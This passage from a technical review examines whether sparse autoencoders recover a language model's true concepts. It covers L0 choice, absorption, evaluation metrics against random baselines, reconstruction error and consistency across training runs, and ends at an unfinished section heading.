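Suppose "French" and "legal" have perpendicular directions f and l and strength 1, but the SAE has only one latent, which has the value 1 on French text and 0 otherwise. The reconstruction is b on all other text and b + d on French text, where b is the offset and d is the atom. The squared error is smallest if each of these equals the average activation of its group, which gives

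d = f + (P(legal | French) − P(legal | not French))·l

The best atom equals the French direction f only if being French and being legal are uncorrelated. If half of French texts are legal but only a tenth of other texts are, the best atom is f + 0.4·l, where l is the legal direction. With equal numbers of French and other texts, this atom reduces the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.17. If instead a tenth of French texts and half of other texts are legal, the best atom is f − 0.4·l, so the French latent subtracts legal content.

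Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Even an SAE of the right width can hedge if too few of its latents are allowed to be active at once.

### When L0 is too low

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this comparison can favor the wrong SAE.

Their smallest test has five perpendicular concepts in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. One concept is positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another SAE from the true solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for the other four concepts each gained a component in the shared concept's direction. When the correlations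 were negative, they gained a component in the opposite direction. A bad starting point cannot explain these errors, since training began at the true solution.

This works the same way as hedging. If the limit forces the "legal" latent to stay off on a French legal text, adding some legal content to the French atom reduces the error. Negative correlations may be the bigger problem in practice, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a "French poetry" latent could gain a meaningless negative "Harry Potter" component.

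They also ran a larger test with 50 perpendicular concepts in 100 dimensions, random correlations and an average of 11 active concepts. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the concepts exactly. At 18 it learned many of them, but at 5 every latent was a mixture. They then built an SAE with the true directions, set its L0 to 5, and compared the two on 100,000 new samples. The SAE with mixed latents reconstructed them more accurately, with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the one with the true concepts.

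When only a few latents may be active, a dictionary that mixes concepts can reconstruct inputs better than the true dictionary. The true dictionary has to leave out about six active concepts on a typical input. The mixed dictionary can partly reconstruct them, because its active latents also carry information about concepts that usually occur together. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their atoms bore little resemblance to the concepts. In this range, researchers who judged training methods by plotting reconstruction against sparsity would reject one that found the true concepts.

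Raising L0 later in training doesn't fully correct the errors caused by starting too low. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end of training, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones.

### Shrinking and vanishing concepts

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an SAE can shrink some values and lose others even when its encoder weights are the true directions. The paper's closed-form solution uses these weights. It applies to SAEs that are trained with only a reconstruction loss, use the same weights in the encoder and decoder, and have no offsets.

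In the paper's example of shrinking, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the encoder outputs the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs it exactly. But in this code the second concept, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

In a more severe case, active concepts vanish from the code. If three concepts have directions at 120 degrees to each other and values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder outputs (0.3, 0, 0). A better encoder could output (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs this activation exactly. It still could not recover the true values, because the three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the activation unchanged.

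The paper derives the difference between the loss that an SAE minimises and the error we care about. If e is the vector of true values minus the code, and the dictionary is correct, the squared reconstruction error is

‖De‖² = ‖e‖² + Σ eᵢeⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different concepts. In the shrinking example, e is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so the squared code error is 1.28. The two opposite directions contribute −1.28, and the reconstruction error is zero.

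However, the claim that the closed-form solution is optimal is too strong. The proof shows only that the average reconstruction error is zero, with positive and negative errors allowed to cancel, and this doesn't rule out a better solution. For example, an SAE with four latents could exactly reconstruct every activation in the plane of the three concepts at 120 degrees, because two perpendicular axes and their opposites are enough, whatever their orientation, as shown earlier. The closed-form solution makes an error whenever two of the concepts occur together.

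The paper uses its result on extreme sparsity, where nothing shrinks or vanishes, to explain why SAEs often seem to work anyway. Its uniqueness theorem shows that if there are also exactly as many latents as concepts, the true dictionary is the only optimal solution.

The uniqueness theorem is also too broad. Its proof covers only two perpendicular concepts, and the theorem fails for four concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating the directions of all four latents by 45 degrees gives another SAE with zero error, but none of the new directions matches a concept's. This SAE needs two active latents to reconstruct each concept, so a limit of one active latent would rule it out.

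*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) claims a more general result, that the best possible solutions recover the true concepts if sparsity, the number of latents and the activation function meet stated conditions. Any such theorem needs conditions that exclude these rotated solutions.

### Reweighting the loss

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also proposes a remedy, which is to weight the activation's coordinates differently in the squared error. Coordinates that mix many concepts get small weights, so their interference matters less. Nobody knows which coordinates these are in a real model, so the method uses a proxy such as variance, assuming that higher variance means less mixing.

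On artificial data with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE came closer to the true values than an ordinary one when the concepts were not very sparse. The two had about the same reconstruction error. Ordinary SAEs separated the concepts much better when the concepts were extremely sparse than when they were less sparse, as the theory predicts.

On Pythia-160M, the researchers could measure only interpretability, using an automated test similar to Cunningham and colleagues'. The stronger of two weightings raised prediction accuracy in all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points (range 0.8 to 6.9). The weaker weighting slightly lowered it in two layers. The researchers also found more consistent latents in an image model, ResNet-18.

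These gains don't show that the latents are closer to true concepts, because merged concepts can be easy to describe too. Reweighting also cannot fix the shrinking example, because the reconstruction error is zero in every coordinate and stays zero whatever the weights are.

### Do real models behave like the artificial data?

Most of the artificial concepts have fixed frequencies and perpendicular directions. This simplicity should make them easier to recover, because perpendicular directions cause no interference for the encoder. If training still prefers the wrong dictionary, adding superposition is unlikely to help. The correlations between the artificial concepts might be unrealistic, however, since it is unknown how strongly the concepts of a real model are correlated.

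The evidence from language models is strongest for absorption and splitting, which researchers have observed directly. Shrinking and vanishing are much harder to check because measuring them requires the true values. The result that mixed atoms reconstruct better than true ones is hard to check for the same reason, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an indirect way to look for mixing.

One way to detect atoms that mix concepts is to compute the overlap between each input's activation and every atom. If each atom represents one concept, most overlaps should be close to zero, because most concepts are absent from any given input. Atoms that mix many concepts overlap with far more inputs. The researchers therefore rank all overlaps in a batch and use as a score one that is far enough down the ranking that the corresponding latent should be inactive. A high score suggests mixing. On the artificial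 data with 50 concepts, the score was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, most of them on 500 million tokens. As L0 fell below roughly 200, the score rose sharply, as it had on the artificial data. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

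The agreement between the score and the classifiers makes this conclusion more plausible, but neither compares the latents with true concepts. The score also doesn't always have a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it is nearly flat above an L0 of 200, so the researchers estimated the correct L0 from the bend in the curve. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to mix fewer concepts than at 200, while others seemed to mix more, which suggests that no single L0 is right for all of them.

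The first-letter experiments also point to a lower L0. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the letter latents had the highest F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal because the results varied by letter.

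## What do good evaluation scores show?

Nobody can count how many of a real language model's true concepts an SAE has recovered, so researchers use scores that don't require knowing those concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores are good evidence that an SAE has recovered the true concepts. They first trained SAEs on artificial activations whose concepts they knew. Then they compared ordinary SAEs on real models with SAEs that had random, untrained parts.

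### Artificial data with 3,200 concepts

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and contained 3,200 concepts with random directions. On average, 20 concepts were active at once, with strengths near 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. The four architectures were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own. A concept counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

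When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 concepts. BatchTopK found only 3. TopK found 99.9%, so the other three did not fail for lack of information. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

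In a more realistic version, the most common concepts occurred on about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest on about 1 in 316,000. All four SAE architectures now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7–9%.

These failures don't contradict the theorems about exact reconstruction, because an explained variance of 0.7 is far from exact. With so many atoms in so few dimensions, even random atoms could reach it. To see this, we can split 3,200 random atoms into 20 groups of 160. For any activation, the best atom in the first group typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.27 with it, so subtracting that atom's contribution removes about 7% of the squared length. Repeating this on the remainder with each of the other groups leaves about 0.93²⁰, or 23%, so the 20 chosen atoms explain about 77% of the variance. An SAE's encoder cannot search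 like this, but the calculation shows that an explained variance of 0.7 doesn't require any correct atoms.

### Why rare concepts go missing

In the version with unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common concepts. The squared error explains why. Suppose an SAE ignores one concept and gets everything else right. On inputs that contain the concept, the error is the concept's strength times its direction. If the direction has length one, the average loss rises by

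p · s²

where p is the share of inputs that contain the concept and s² is its average squared strength on those inputs.

Suppose "French" occurs on 1 token in 20 and "Quebec" on 1 in 20,000, both with strength 1. Ignoring "French" adds 0.05 to the loss, and ignoring "Quebec" adds 0.00005. "Quebec" would have to be about 32 times as strong for ignoring it to add as much. A spare latent that reduces the error on French text by 1%, perhaps by splitting "French" into two variants, lowers the loss ten times as much as a perfect "Quebec" latent would.

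The same formula gives each concept's share of the variance in the experiment. The rarer half of the concepts, 1,600 in all, account for about 0.7% of it, while the most common 9% account for nearly 60%. An SAE could miss the entire rarer half and still have an explained variance above 0.99. The SAEs here had enough latents to represent every concept, so they could learn the rare ones without giving up common ones. But a rare concept contributes little to the gradient, so training pushes the SAE only weakly towards learning it.

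### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the atoms may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's directions are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

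If a score measures how well an SAE has learned the model's concepts, these baselines should do much worse than an ordinary SAE.

The researchers used four scores. The first was explained variance. The second was an automated interpretability test like Cunningham and colleagues', except that the language model only had to guess which of 100 texts activate a latent. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the third, sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classifies new texts. For the fourth, causal editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the city's language.

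In the headline results, the baselines score close to ordinary SAEs: 0.79 versus 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieves all four scores. The gaps vary more in the full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
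|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the ordinary SAE on single-latent probing but is much worse at reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing but is clearly worse at probing with five latents. Random guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks, so small gaps in probing scores matter more than they would if chance were 0.

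Across three layers and two architectures, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of single-latent probing and 20 of 30 of causal editing. (These counts include some weaker ways of choosing the random weights.) The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs is therefore too strong. In an earlier abstract, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They now conclude, more cautiously, that the scores are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and describe this as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

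### How random are the baselines?

The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. The encoder determines this, and it is fully trained in both decoder baselines, so it can learn to detect French text even if the corresponding atom points in a random direction. The good scores of these baselines therefore show that an SAE can have interpretable latents even when its dictionary is wrong, but not that interpretable latents arise by chance. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for that question, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

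The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees, so it can become

0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to r. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in such a large space r is nearly perpendicular to any given concept. Training can therefore choose u to be almost exactly the concept's direction. The atom then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept, whereas a random atom typically has about 0.02.

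Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within 37 degrees of any of the random starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This practically rules out an atom that points straight at the concept, but an atom could still point partly towards it. Such an atom would fail the 0.8 threshold for recovery. The baseline therefore shows that good scores don't require dictionary recovery, but not that random directions work as well as learned ones.

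With stricter limits, the atoms can learn less. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, explained variance falls to 0.69 and the causal editing score to 0.68, while the single-latent probing score stays at 0.64. Even then, an atom can have a cosine similarity of about 0.31 with a concept, roughly 15 times the typical chance value.

Korznikov and colleagues designed this baseline after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, yet most of its atoms were still close to their random starting directions. They suspect that SAEs mostly learn to combine nearly random atoms efficiently. But a minority of atoms that had moved further may have accounted for much of the explained variance, since the SAE with every atom held to 0.95 similarity with its starting direction reached only 0.69 after full training.

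The causal editing results depend on the layer and the task. Shi and colleagues point out that only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is informative, because ordinary SAEs and baselines all scored close to 0.5 on the other two layers tested. They also cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues changed a few latents and checked whether this had the same effect as changing the names in the sentence. A frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs, so this task distinguishes learned from random atoms.

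Reconstruction can also distinguish learned atoms from random ones if we look at the variance they leave unexplained. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the frozen-decoder baseline on vectors that summarise satellite data for each spot on Earth. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, random atoms leave 22% unexplained and learned atoms leave 2.7%. So in this case an explained variance of 0.97 is evidence of learning, but 0.78 is not. The higher score shows that the atoms fit the data, which the wrong dictionaries in earlier sections also did.

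Korznikov and colleagues draw one inference that conflicts with their own argument. The baselines also score close to ordinary TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and the researchers take this as a sign that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. But if we cannot tell from the scores whether an SAE has recovered the concepts, we cannot conclude from them that TopK failed to.

### Networks that have learned nothing

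One can also randomise the network an SAE is trained on, rather than parts of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies of these models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, they found similar interpretability and reconstruction scores for the trained and random models.

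Activations in a random network still depend on the input, so this result does not show that SAEs find concepts where none exist. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and random layers needn't erase the differences between tokens. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe correctly. The word is one of the variables that produced the activation, even though the network has learned nothing about it.

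A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* supports this reading. The commenter points out that all three sample latents from the random network in the paper's appendix respond to single tokens. The commenter accepts the results as valid but attributes them partly to how the automated test works. If so, the test gives high scores both to latents for single words and to latents for abstract ideas, and the average score doesn't show which kind an SAE has found.

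Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder has found the true concepts when they already know what those concepts are. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on a small model trained to predict chess moves. Because the researchers knew the position of every piece, they could check whether latents corresponded to facts about the board.

| Method | Classifying board properties | Reconstructing the board |
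|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs clearly found something the model had learned. But they missed much of the board information, even though probes could recover almost all of it from the activations.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an image model. The paper's own scores, which match latents to concepts that people labelled in the images, were much lower for an untrained SAE or random activations than for the trained SAEs. Another score was about the same, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

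### Do better scores mean better recovery?

A score can be too high for random baselines and still be useful for ranking SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this for SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE evaluations. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on artificial data with 16,384 concepts, with hierarchies and correlations among them. He then compared the benchmark's scores with dictionary recovery, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms and concepts.

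Sparse probing tracked dictionary recovery fairly well. For single concepts among the 4,096 most frequent, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and dictionary recovery was 0.70 with one latent and 0.49 with 16. But with 16 latents, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while dictionary recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore have a nearly perfect probing score when its atoms are, on average, more than 50 degrees away from their concepts.

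Two other scores failed badly. Spurious correlation removal measures whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Chanin built a perfect SAE with the true directions and exact values for the 4,096 most frequent concepts, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off latents damages one classifier without damaging related ones. At its default setting, it did not correlate with dictionary recovery. In some settings, both scores got worse as training continued. Chanin could not test automated interpretability or causal editing in this way, because his artificial concepts have no meaning that can be put into words.

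Explained variance sometimes ranks SAEs correctly by how well they recover the true concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four architectures on the same kind of artificial data, each with an L0 of 20 and again with an L0 of 100. TopK with an L0 of 100 had the best reconstruction, explaining 95% of the variance, and the highest average cosine similarity between a concept and its nearest atom, at 0.83. Matryoshka with an L0 of 20 had the worst reconstruction, at 77%, and the lowest average similarity, at 0.31. The eight SAEs rank in the same order by explained variance as by average similarity, except for one neighboring pair.

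This is evidence that reconstruction and recovery can improve together, but the pattern depends on which SAEs one compares. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose encoders use matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, reconstruct this kind of data well but recover its concepts poorly. These SAEs use the overlaps between concepts instead of finding the concepts themselves, much as the random atoms did in the calculation above. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's mixed dictionary likewise reconstructed the data better than the true one when L0 was too low.

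On real models, SAEs with equal reconstruction can also differ in how well single latents match known concepts. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares three BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B. The standard encoder scores each latent by the inner product of the activation with the latent's direction, so long activations produce large values. The two alternative encoders use cosine similarity. All three SAEs reconstructed equally well, but accuracy on known concepts using one latent was 0.67 for the standard SAE and 0.81 for both alternatives. Automated interpretability scores did not reflect this difference and were between 19% and 21% for all three.

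### Squared error and the model's behavior

Even if we only wanted a copy that works as well as the original, squared error would be a poor measure of success. Let g be the gradient of some output of the model, such as the log-probability of the next word, with respect to the activation. Replacing the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ changes the output by approximately

g · (x̂ − x)

The change is zero if the error is perpendicular to g, and as large as an error of that length can cause if it points along g. The squared error is the same in both cases.

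An SAE can therefore learn many latents for something the model hardly uses. Shi and colleagues cite Braun and colleagues (2024), who found that the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model had no effect on the model's behavior after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs used two.

A small part of the variance can also have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) estimated which directions make a language model more likely to produce particular words. They then split vectors for concepts into a sparse combination of these directions and a remainder. The combination typically contained only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped this part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the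 remainder. The result comes from a self-published report on proprietary models, and nobody has tested how much of the small, influential part an SAE reconstructs. But if the training loss weights every direction by its variance, failing to reconstruct that part increases the loss only slightly.

SAE errors may even disturb a model's next-token predictions more than one would expect from their length alone. The forum post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reaches this conclusion by comparing the effect of SAE reconstructions with the effect of random perturbations of the activations.

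These errors are partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs also have large errors on mostly the same texts as smaller ones. Some of this structure could arise even if the SAE missed no concepts. For example, if every reconstruction had the right direction but was 10% too short, the error would be 0.1 times the activation, which is perfectly predictable.

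The part of the error that a linear function cannot predict is harder to dismiss. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce it by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for better codes for each input. This helped only very slightly, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier layers reduced this part more.

Making the SAE wider may not remove the error either. Shi and colleagues give the formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For an SAE with m latents, the unexplained share of the variance is about

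0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. If the trend continued as more latents were added, almost 19% would always remain. That constant is an extrapolation, not a proven limit, but one possible reason for it is that activations contain a dense part that is not a sparse sum of directions. The model x = D∗z∗ would then be incomplete for real activations.

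The unexplained remainder also matters to people who use SAE latents to explain a model's behavior. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 100 latents and other components accounted for most of the behavior. They kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors in the computation as separate components. Removing these errors from the main activations severely disrupted the model, so their explanation relied on a part of the activation that no latent describes.

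## Does agreement between training runs show that concepts are real?

SAE training starts from random weights, so we can train a second SAE on the same activations from a different random start and check whether it learns the same latents. This test doesn't require knowing the true concepts, so it is one of the few tests of recovery available for language models. We would expect a latent that stands for a variable the model uses to appear in other training runs too, while a latent that appears in only one run may be an accident of the random start.

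### Matching two SAEs

To compare two SAEs, researchers first pair their latents one to one, much as they match latents to known concepts in artificial data. They use the standard Hungarian algorithm to find the exact pairing with the highest total cosine similarity between atoms. The average similarity of the paired atoms measures the SAEs' agreement on atoms. To measure agreement on codes, they run both SAEs on the same inputs and correlate the values of the paired latents.

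Two SAEs can have identical atoms and still produce different codes for the same input. In the Quebec example, both could have the true dictionary, yet one might represent a French contract with the "French" and "legal" latents and the other with the "Quebec" latent alone.

Two SAEs can have the same atoms and still give different codes, but the reverse is much harder. If they give the same code on every input, finding the atoms with the smallest squared error is an ordinary linear regression, which has only one solution unless some latent is a linear combination of the others. Two fully trained decoders would therefore have the same atoms as well, so agreement on codes is the stricter test. In tests on two image models and two language models, Choi and colleagues found that SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder came close to the best method on agreement between atoms but did much worse on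 agreement between codes.

Agreement on atoms can also be misleadingly high if an SAE learns many near-copies of the same direction. In one test on the image model CLIP, Choi and colleagues found that about three quarters of the 12,288 atoms were duplicates, yet the average similarity between runs was 0.84.

### Why two studies disagree about consistency

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025; ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose paired latents from two SAEs twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

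Most latents had either a close counterpart in the other SAE or nothing similar. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a given SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these "orphans" were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on single characters inside longer words.

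Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that paired atoms had an average similarity of 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. They call this score a mean correlation coefficient, but it compares only the atoms, not the codes.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
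|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of latents that match on both encoder and decoder | Average cosine similarity of paired atoms |
| Part of Pythia-160M | Output of a feedforward layer | Residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| TopK result | 42% | 0.82 |

The two results are on different scales, because an average also includes the similarity of poor matches. If 42% of latents matched at a similarity of 0.95 and the rest at 0.3, the average would be 0.57. That is still far below 0.82, so the measure alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In one comparison, Song and colleagues found that 83% of the paired atoms had a similarity above 0.58, which also suggests their SAEs agreed more.

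The settings probably account for much of the rest. Song and colleagues chose the configuration of each architecture that gave the highest agreement. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Their SAEs also had half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose's. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rises when an SAE has fewer latents or a smaller k. They also found that it rises with longer training, which should have favored their own SAEs, since they trained on 16 times as many tokens.

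The two papers rank ReLU and TopK SAEs in opposite order, which is harder to explain. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. The same was true of Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed most and ReLU SAEs least on both of their models, with ReLU scoring only 0.47 on Pythia-160M.

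ReLU scored low partly because many of its latents almost never fired. Such latents receive little training, so there is no reason to expect their atoms to agree between runs. ReLU's most consistent setting on Pythia-160M also used the strongest L1 penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. Neither ranking seems safe to generalise.

Averages also hide large differences between latents. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, paired latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. A rare concept adds little to the loss, so we expect an SAE to learn it less reliably. An overall average of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence that a particular rare latent would appear in another run.

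### Does agreement track recovery?

Choi and colleagues compared agreement between runs with recovery of the true concepts on 16 kinds of artificial data, which differed in the number of concepts and how unequal their frequencies were. Across methods and kinds of data, the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes. In a small test with 16 concepts, Song and colleagues found that agreement and recovery rose together as TopK SAEs trained, and recovery reached 0.97.

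Part of this correlation follows from geometry. If two atoms are each within 10 degrees of the same true direction, they are within 20 degrees of each other. So two runs with high recovery must agree, at least when there are no spare latents. But agreement doesn't guarantee high recovery, because two atoms can be close to each other and both far from the true direction. The correlation of 0.99 is informative mainly because it shows that SAEs with poor recovery also tended to disagree in these tests.

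However, the tests left out the conditions most likely to make SAEs agree on a wrong answer. Choi and colleagues' concepts occurred independently of each other, so the data had no frequent combinations or hierarchies that could lead SAEs to the same error. Real text probably does. In the absorption example, the loss favors a merged atom for "short" over the true one. If every run finds this solution, their agreement is 1 on both atoms and codes, even though no "starts with S" latent activates on "short".

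More training would not reveal the mistake, because it would only bring any runs that still differed to the same wrong solution. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, is an extreme case of consistent wrong answers. It normally gives the same directions every time, apart from sign, but perpendicular directions can't match concepts that overlap in superposition.

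Runs can also agree because they started from the same initial weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Another group had reported successfully matching latents between SAEs on neighboring layers of that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to this result. Their explanation is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues found that many atoms stay close to their starting directions for much of training.

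Low agreement can be misleading too. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with only 80 concepts. Recovery was 0.95, but agreement was 0.77. The SAEs had learned several slightly different versions of each concept, and the versions varied between runs. A researcher without access to the true concepts would underestimate how well these SAEs had recovered them.

Song and colleagues also tried the opposite, with 80 latents and 800 concepts in 20 dimensions. Recovery fell to 0.74 and agreement to 0.62, and they attribute both drops to the SAE having too few latents. But a recovery of 0.74 is only slightly better than chance, because with 800 random directions in 20 dimensions, the one closest to any given atom typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.67 with it. This test is therefore weak evidence that agreement tracks recovery. They also caution that consistency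 cannot replace tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Statistical and structural identifiability

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, give names to the two properties that agreement and recovery are meant to measure. A model is statistically identifiable if every solution that minimises its loss, given unlimited data, produces the same representation up to some simple change, such as reordering. Their definition also allows a small error ε:

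‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε

Here f and f′ are the functions that compute the representations in two such solutions, and h is one of the permitted changes. A model is structurally identifiable if its representation also matches a hidden variable that produced the data. The true variables don't appear in the inequality, so a model can satisfy it perfectly while representing something else.

Statistical identifiability implies structural identifiability only under assumptions about how the hidden variables produce the data. Nelson and colleagues prove structural identifiability for autoencoders that reconstruct perfectly, provided that the data-generating process roughly preserves distances between nearby points. Their proof of statistical identifiability doesn't require perfect reconstruction. Their theorems aren't about sparse autoencoders, but the distinction between the two properties applies there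 too. In the "short" example, the merged solution can be statistically identifiable but is not structurally identifiable, which comparing runs could never reveal.

Disagreement between runs doesn't disprove statistical identifiability either. The definition covers solutions that minimize the loss, but training may stop at a local optimum, a solution that is only better than those near it. Paulo and Belrose attribute their results to the many local optima in the SAE loss. The loss might still have a single best dictionary that neither run found.

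What disagreement rules out depends on how many concepts there are. Suppose there are exactly as many concepts as latents, and two SAEs share 30% of their latents. If a share a of the first SAE's latents and a share b of the second's are correct, at least a + b − 1 of the concepts must have a correct latent in both. Those latents would count as shared, so

a + b − 1 ≤ 0.3

On average, then, at most 65% of the latents in the two SAEs can be correct. But if the model has many more concepts than either SAE has latents, both SAEs could be entirely correct and have found different concepts. In that case, disagreement shows only that neither SAE has found everything, not that the orphan for Supreme Court citations is an artefact.

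### Is there a unique set of concepts?

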